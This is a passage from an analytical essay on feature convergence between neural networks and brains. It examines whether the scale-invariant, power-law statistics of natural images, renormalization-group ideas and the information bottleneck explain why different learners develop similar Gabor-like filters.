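*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to concepts. It predicts that learners will converge when they have similar data, similar pressures and goals, and a limited range of solutions, but that the agreement may disappear if one of these changes. For example, image classifiers and people agree about ordinary pictures of apples, yet a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The post cites Fort and colleagues, who trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these networks took changes that people could understand, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud to make it a mountain. On the post's account, handling several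 resolutions was a condition for convergence that ordinary classifiers lacked.

The post presents this as a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself provides simple summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, that many kinds of learner will discover. One reader replied that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two sides of the same phenomenon. That seems right about wings, but it doesn't establish how much a learner can change before it stops finding the same solution.

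The analogy with convergent evolution is weakest when a shared feature has no benefit. Biologists usually explain convergence by showing how a feature helped organisms survive. But the first-layer frequency profile that Chowers and Weiss measured appears even in networks trained on random labels, where it has no obvious use. The profile is therefore more like a shared pattern of growth than a shared adaptation.

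Brains also acquire their features through several processes. Evolution shapes the circuit, spontaneous activity can refine it before birth, and experience adjusts it afterwards. Schmidt and Wolf note that raising animals among stripes can change their orientation preferences without erasing the columns, probably because the columns begin to form before birth. A network's filters start as random numbers, and a single training process shapes them. Brains are also constrained by energy and wiring, which an ordinary training objective doesn't include.

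Researchers can't repeat the evolution of mammals with a different ancestor, but they can change a network's design and train it again. A closer counterpart to the owl would be a network whose design was not influenced by V1, trained on images that no photographer framed.

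## Are the explanations rivals if natural images are themselves scale-invariant?

Coarse-graining may be more useful for describing photographs than for describing networks. Pictures of a forest have much the same statistics when blocks of pixels are averaged together, and the same is true of a magnet at its critical point. This suggests that the two explanations can be combined, with renormalization explaining the statistics that scenes share and those statistics explaining the filters.

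### Measurements in a forest

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, analysed photographs they took of woods in New Jersey, 45 with a wide view of 15 degrees of visual angle and 25 with a narrow view of 3 degrees. For each pixel they calculated the contrast, $\phi=\ln(I/I_0)$, where $I$ is the brightness and $I_0$ is set for each picture so that its average contrast is zero.

They then averaged the contrast over blocks of $N$ by $N$ pixels, with $N$ doubling from 1 to 32, and divided each set of averages by its typical size. The histograms of the six sets had the same shape. Histograms of the gradient, which measures how fast the contrast changes from place to place, also matched. Averaging and rescaling are the two parts of a renormalization step, so in these respects the collection of photographs looks like a fixed point.

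The shared shape was far from Gaussian, with tails that fell off roughly exponentially. If the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 block were independent, the central limit theorem would make their average almost exactly Gaussian. Ruderman and Bialek concluded that pixels are correlated over very long distances, and compared these correlations to those in a physical system at a critical point.

The power spectrum $S(k)$, which measures how much of the contrast varies at each spatial frequency $k$, followed

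$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},\qquad \eta=0.19\pm0.01,$$

over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies. If $\eta$ were zero, every doubling of frequency would contain the same amount of variation, and no scale would stand out. With $\eta=0.19$, each doubling contains about 14% more than the one below it. In an idealized image with this spectrum at all frequencies, averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 would reduce the typical contrast by only 28%. For independent pixels, the reduction would be 97%.

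This scale invariance is a property of the collection of images as a whole. Ruderman and Bialek point out that a single photograph need not look like a fractal. It may, for example, be full of tree trunks of one width.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes a follow-up in which Ruderman turned each pixel black if its contrast was below zero and white if it was above. This discarded nearly all the information about shading, but $\eta$ only rose from 0.19 to 0.20.

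### Objects that hide one another

Ruderman explained the power law with a simple model in which cardboard cut-outs of various sizes, each painted a random shade of grey, fall at random places on an endless plane. Later cut-outs partly cover earlier ones, as near objects hide distant ones. The image is the plane seen from above.

Take two points separated by a distance $x$, and consider the last cut-out to land on at least one of them. If it covers both, they show the same object. If it covers only one, they show different objects. The probability that they show the same object is therefore

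$$P_{\text{same}}(x)=\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)},$$

where $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that a cut-out covers both points or exactly one. Different objects have unrelated shades, so the correlation between the two points is $C_0P_{\text{same}}(x)$, with $C_0$ a constant.

The exponent then depends on the sizes of the cut-outs. Suppose the number with width $r$ falls as $r^{-(3+\eta)}$. Only a cut-out at least about as wide as $x$ can cover both points, and its chance of doing so grows roughly with its area, so

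$$p_2(x)\;\propto\;\int_x^\infty r^2\,r^{-(3+\eta)}\,dr\;\propto\;x^{-\eta}.$$

At large separations, $p_1+p_2$ approaches a constant, so the correlation also falls as $x^{-\eta}$. In two dimensions, this corresponds to a power spectrum of $1/k^{2-\eta}$.

A simple scene can produce an exponent near zero. In a flat wood with evenly scattered trees of one size, the number of trees at a given distance increases in proportion to the distance, while their apparent width decreases in inverse proportion. The number of trees with apparent width $r$ is then proportional to $r^{-3}$, the borderline case of $\eta=0$. Real woods are less regular, but objects at many distances will generally have a wide range of apparent sizes.

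The model also explains the black-and-white result. Repainting the cut-outs in two shades changes $C_0$ but not $P_{\text{same}}$. Changing their shape changes only the constant in front of the power law. Many details of a scene are therefore irrelevant to the exponent, and we can show this by direct calculation, without a renormalization flow.

In an earlier draft, Batterman and Woodward emphasize Ruderman's argument that the power law comes from where object boundaries occur, not from how sharp they are. But Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments with sharp-edged images showed that sharpness matters a great deal for filters.

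### Power laws in image datasets

The photographs used to train networks also have power-law statistics. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, examined five datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, faces, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They calculated the covariance matrix of the pixels in each and ranked its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. After about the first ten, the eigenvalues followed

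$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-1-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and ½, until a final tail of very small ones.

Batterman and Woodward regard this as the same scaling that Ruderman found, but the exponents don't match. The principal components of photographs are roughly waves, and the number of waves with frequency below $k$ grows as $k^2$, so Ruderman and Bialek's spectrum would give $\lambda_i\propto i^{-0.905}$, or $\alpha\approx-0.1$. The clothing dataset has $\alpha\approx0.25$. Part of the difference may come from how people compose pictures for datasets, often with one object in the middle. Fluids and magnets have the same exponent, so power laws with different exponents are a weaker kind of agreement.

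Levi and Oz do place the datasets in a single universality class, but in the sense used in random matrix theory. For each pair of adjacent gaps between eigenvalues, they divided the smaller gap by the larger. This ratio averages 0.536 for a broad class of large random symmetric matrices, compared with 0.386 if the eigenvalues are scattered independently. The image datasets matched 0.536, but so did uncorrelated Gaussian noise, so membership of this class can't distinguish natural images from noise.

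They also reproduced the power law with artificial Gaussian data. The coordinates of these data were independent and differed only in their variances, so the data contained no edges, objects or neighbouring pixels that resembled each other. The eigenvalues of a real dataset don't depend on how the pixels are arranged either. If we rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, the pictures would become unrecognizable but the eigenvalues would stay the same. In a companion paper, *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023), the two physicists state that the matrix from which the eigenvalues are computed holds no spatial information.

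Power-law eigenvalues are also common outside vision. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) mentions recordings from populations of neurons and comparisons of protein sequences as examples, and proposes a null model for data whose only structure is that its variances follow a power law. A power-law spectrum in photographs is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to photographs.

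One of Levi and Oz's results bears on feature convergence. The power law and the gap statistics stabilized once the number of images was about equal to the number of pixels in each, which is far fewer images than these datasets contain. Two networks trained on different halves of a large dataset would therefore be trained on data with nearly the same spectrum.

### Combining the two explanations

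Simon and colleagues list power-law spectra and structure at many scales among the properties that image and audio datasets share, and they think such properties partly explain why one learning algorithm works on seemingly unrelated data. A defender of the fixed-point explanation could argue that the details that distinguish forests from streets may average out, leaving statistics common to all scenes. Every learner would then face the same statistics and learn similar filters. The explanations would not be rivals, because the fixed point would explain why scenes share statistics, and the shared statistics would explain why learners develop similar filters.

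The first step needs more than scale invariance, because universality requires different starting points to approach the same fixed point under coarse-graining. Ruderman and Bialek's histograms already coincide at the level of single pixels, so their measurements don't show an approach to a fixed point, only that averaging leaves the collection's statistics unchanged. Averaging also doesn't bring every image to this state. A close-up of gravel has no correlations much longer than a pebble, so its statistics would become Gaussian when averaged over large enough blocks. In Ruderman's model, two scenes with different distributions of object size keep different values of the exponent $\eta$ however much we coarse-grain them.

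It is therefore simpler to explain the shared statistics by a constraint common to the images, which is that scenes contain opaque objects at many distances.

Scale invariance helps explain one aspect of feature convergence, the similarity between the first layers of networks trained on tiny thumbnails and on large photographs. If a set of filters is the best one for a scale-invariant collection of images, doubling the size of every filter must give an equally good set, apart from effects of the pixel grid and the image borders. Filters learned from an eye and from a camera that sample the same scene at different resolutions should therefore have the same shape when measured in units of each one's own receptors or pixels.

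This argument relates filters of different sizes but does not determine their shape, since waves that cover the whole image satisfy it as well as Gabor functions do. The value of $\eta$ doesn't determine the shape either. It reflects only pair correlations, which lead to Gabor-like filters only if the learner begins with local windows.

The non-Gaussian histograms look more promising, because localized filters depend on higher-order statistics and these histograms keep their shape after averaging. But they may mostly reflect variation in contrast. When Ruderman and Bialek subtracted the local average from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation, calculated over 5 by 5 pixels, the histograms of contrast and gradient became close to those of Gaussian images. Such variation doesn't favor oriented filters, as in the contrast model of Eichhorn and colleagues. Coarse-graining could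 still preserve edges in the relations between several pixels, which a histogram of single values doesn't measure.

### Generalization and features

Batterman and Woodward make the most developed philosophical case that image statistics explain the success of deep networks. Batterman defends renormalization explanations in physics, but here he and Woodward attribute much of the networks' success to specific structure that the datasets share.

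Batterman and Woodward mainly ask why networks generalize, meaning why they do well on images outside their training set. A large network often has more parameters than training examples and can fit almost any set of labels. Classical statistical learning theory bounds the error on new data without assuming anything about how the data are distributed, and for such a flexible network the bound is too loose to be useful. Batterman and Woodward answer that photographs have a particular structure. Brightness varies little within an object and jumps at its boundary, and this pattern recurs at every scale. Few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog. Gradient descent tends to find fairly smooth functions, which suit data of this kind.

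They support this with two comparisons. A network can memorize images with random labels, but it then fails on new images, even though its capacity is unchanged. Networks also do worse than decision-tree methods on tabular data, which lacks the smoothness of images.

These comparisons concern generalization, but networks can learn similar features without generalizing. Chowers and Weiss found that training on random labels, which makes generalization impossible, barely changes the frequency profile of the first layer. So the structure that lets a network recognize new cats isn't necessarily what makes its early filters resemble another network's. Batterman and Woodward also leave open whether the correlations that networks use correspond to anything people would recognize as a feature.

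Their claim about higher-order correlations is more relevant to features. They motivate it with an example from materials science. Take a block made of alternating layers of an insulator and a conductor, in equal amounts, with heat diffusivities of 1 and 9. Along the layers, the block's effective diffusivity is the ordinary average, 5. Across them it is the harmonic average,

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{1}+\frac{0.5}{9}\right)^{-1}=1.8.$$

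The arrangement of the materials in the block thus matters, as well as the amount of each. Physicists describe more complicated arrangements by correlations among two, three or more points. Batterman and Woodward propose that networks do something similar, going from pixels to "dog" or "cat" through correlations at intermediate scales.

Batterman and Woodward worked with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch to test whether such correlations could separate categories, using black-and-white handwritten digits. For each digit, they plotted the probability that two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white. When they added a third pixel at a fixed offset, the plots distinguished the digits better, for example sevens from fours. They compared the plots by eye. The result shows that the information is available, but not whether networks use it.

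As evidence that they do, Batterman and Woodward cite Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, who studied the order in which networks learn statistics. In a simple example, a single artificial neuron learns to separate two rectangular clouds of points with a straight line. The line first depends only on the average position of each cloud, then also on the covariances. Third-order statistics contribute nothing because the clouds are symmetrical, and fourth-order statistics finally bring the line close to the best position. Networks trained on simplified copies of CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. This ordering fits the delayed rise in kurtosis that Ricci and colleagues observed.

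Batterman and Woodward compare this sequence to calculations in quantum field theory that start from a Gaussian and add corrections. The resemblance is to a method of approximation, not to a renormalization flow. In the central limit theorem, each step of coarse-graining shrinks the higher cumulants, whereas training makes the network more sensitive to them.

The value of $\eta$ and the difference between real datasets and uncorrelated noise don't support their conclusion that the data have structure a Gaussian lacks. A Gaussian image can have any power spectrum, and Levi and Oz matched the datasets' eigenvalues with Gaussian data. Ruderman and Bialek's histograms and the three-pixel correlations are better evidence of higher-order structure.

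The argument also does not meet Batterman's own standard for explaining universality, which requires showing why the other details are irrelevant. For images, this would mean identifying which higher-order correlations determine a network's features and proving that the others can vary without changing those features.

### Compression and renormalization

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick objected to earlier analogies with renormalization that a coarse-graining scheme has to specify what it should preserve. The information bottleneck, a method of compression, makes this choice explicit. It compresses a variable $X$ into a simpler variable $\tilde X$ while keeping information about a third variable, $Y$, by minimizing

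$$I(X;\tilde X)-\beta\,I(\tilde X;Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalizes keeping detail, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to information about $Y$.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that for certain physical systems this method finds what the renormalization group calls relevant. They considered a system at its critical point on the surface of a long cylinder. $X$ is one section of the cylinder, and $Y$ is everything beyond a wide buffer zone, so the compression has to keep whatever in the section is informative about distant parts. When $\beta$ is small, the best choice is to keep nothing. The first feature appears at

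$$\beta_c\approx e^{4\pi\Delta L_B/L},$$

where $L_B$ is the length of the buffer, $L$ is the circumference and $\Delta$ is the scaling dimension of the system's most relevant quantity, which determines how slowly its correlations decay. Just above this threshold, the compressed variable depends on the section only through that quantity. For the two-dimensional Ising model, $\Delta$ is 1/8, so $\beta_c$ is about 23 for a buffer twice as long as the circumference. The relevant quantity is the magnetization, and a numerical solution on a small cylinder agreed closely with the theory.

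The derivation assumes that interactions are short-range and that a field theory describes the system. Photographs may not satisfy these assumptions, since one large object can link pixels across the whole picture. Even if the result applied, it would probably not produce Gabor filters. The counterpart of magnetization in a photograph is average brightness, which is the most obvious thing you can infer about one part of a scene from a distant part. A simple cell with balanced excitation and inhibition does not respond to average brightness, so being relevant in the physicist's sense is different from being useful to an early visual system.

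Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, studied the case in which $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. They proved that two optimal compressions in a row are equivalent to a single optimal compression, with

$$\beta=\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{\beta_1+\beta_2-1}.$$

Renormalization steps combine in a similar way, since coarse-graining by a factor of 2 and then 3 is the same as coarse-graining by 6. For the compressions, the corresponding factor is $b=\beta/(\beta-1)$. For example, two compressions with $\beta=3$ each have $b=1.5$. Together they give $\beta=1.8$ and $b=2.25$, which is 1.5 squared. The method keeps a component of $X$ only if $Y$ predicts enough of its variance. The required share is one third after the first compression and about 56% after the second.

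Kline and Palmer also connect these compressions to a family of renormalization methods that suppress fine detail gradually instead of cutting it off at a sharp boundary. The choice of $Y$ determines what counts as fine detail, and the resulting components need not be waves. Renormalization can therefore include a learner's objective, because a different $Y$ gives different features. But Kline and Palmer note that a purely Gaussian theory has no anomalous exponents like the measured $\eta$. Any invertible linear transformation of the compressed variable is also equally good, so the theory determines individual filters even less than whitening does.

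A third approach starts from wavelets, which are localized patterns at many scales. In 2022, Marchand and colleagues used them to build a probability model of physical fields one scale at a time, with each finer level of detail depending on the coarser ones. Their method can learn the interactions at each scale from example fields and then generate new fields, and it avoids the slowdown of ordinary sampling methods near a critical point. It comes closer than the bottleneck results to renormalizing actual images. However, the researcher chooses the wavelets in advance, and a theory of feature convergence would have to explain why networks and brains learn localized patterns without being given them.
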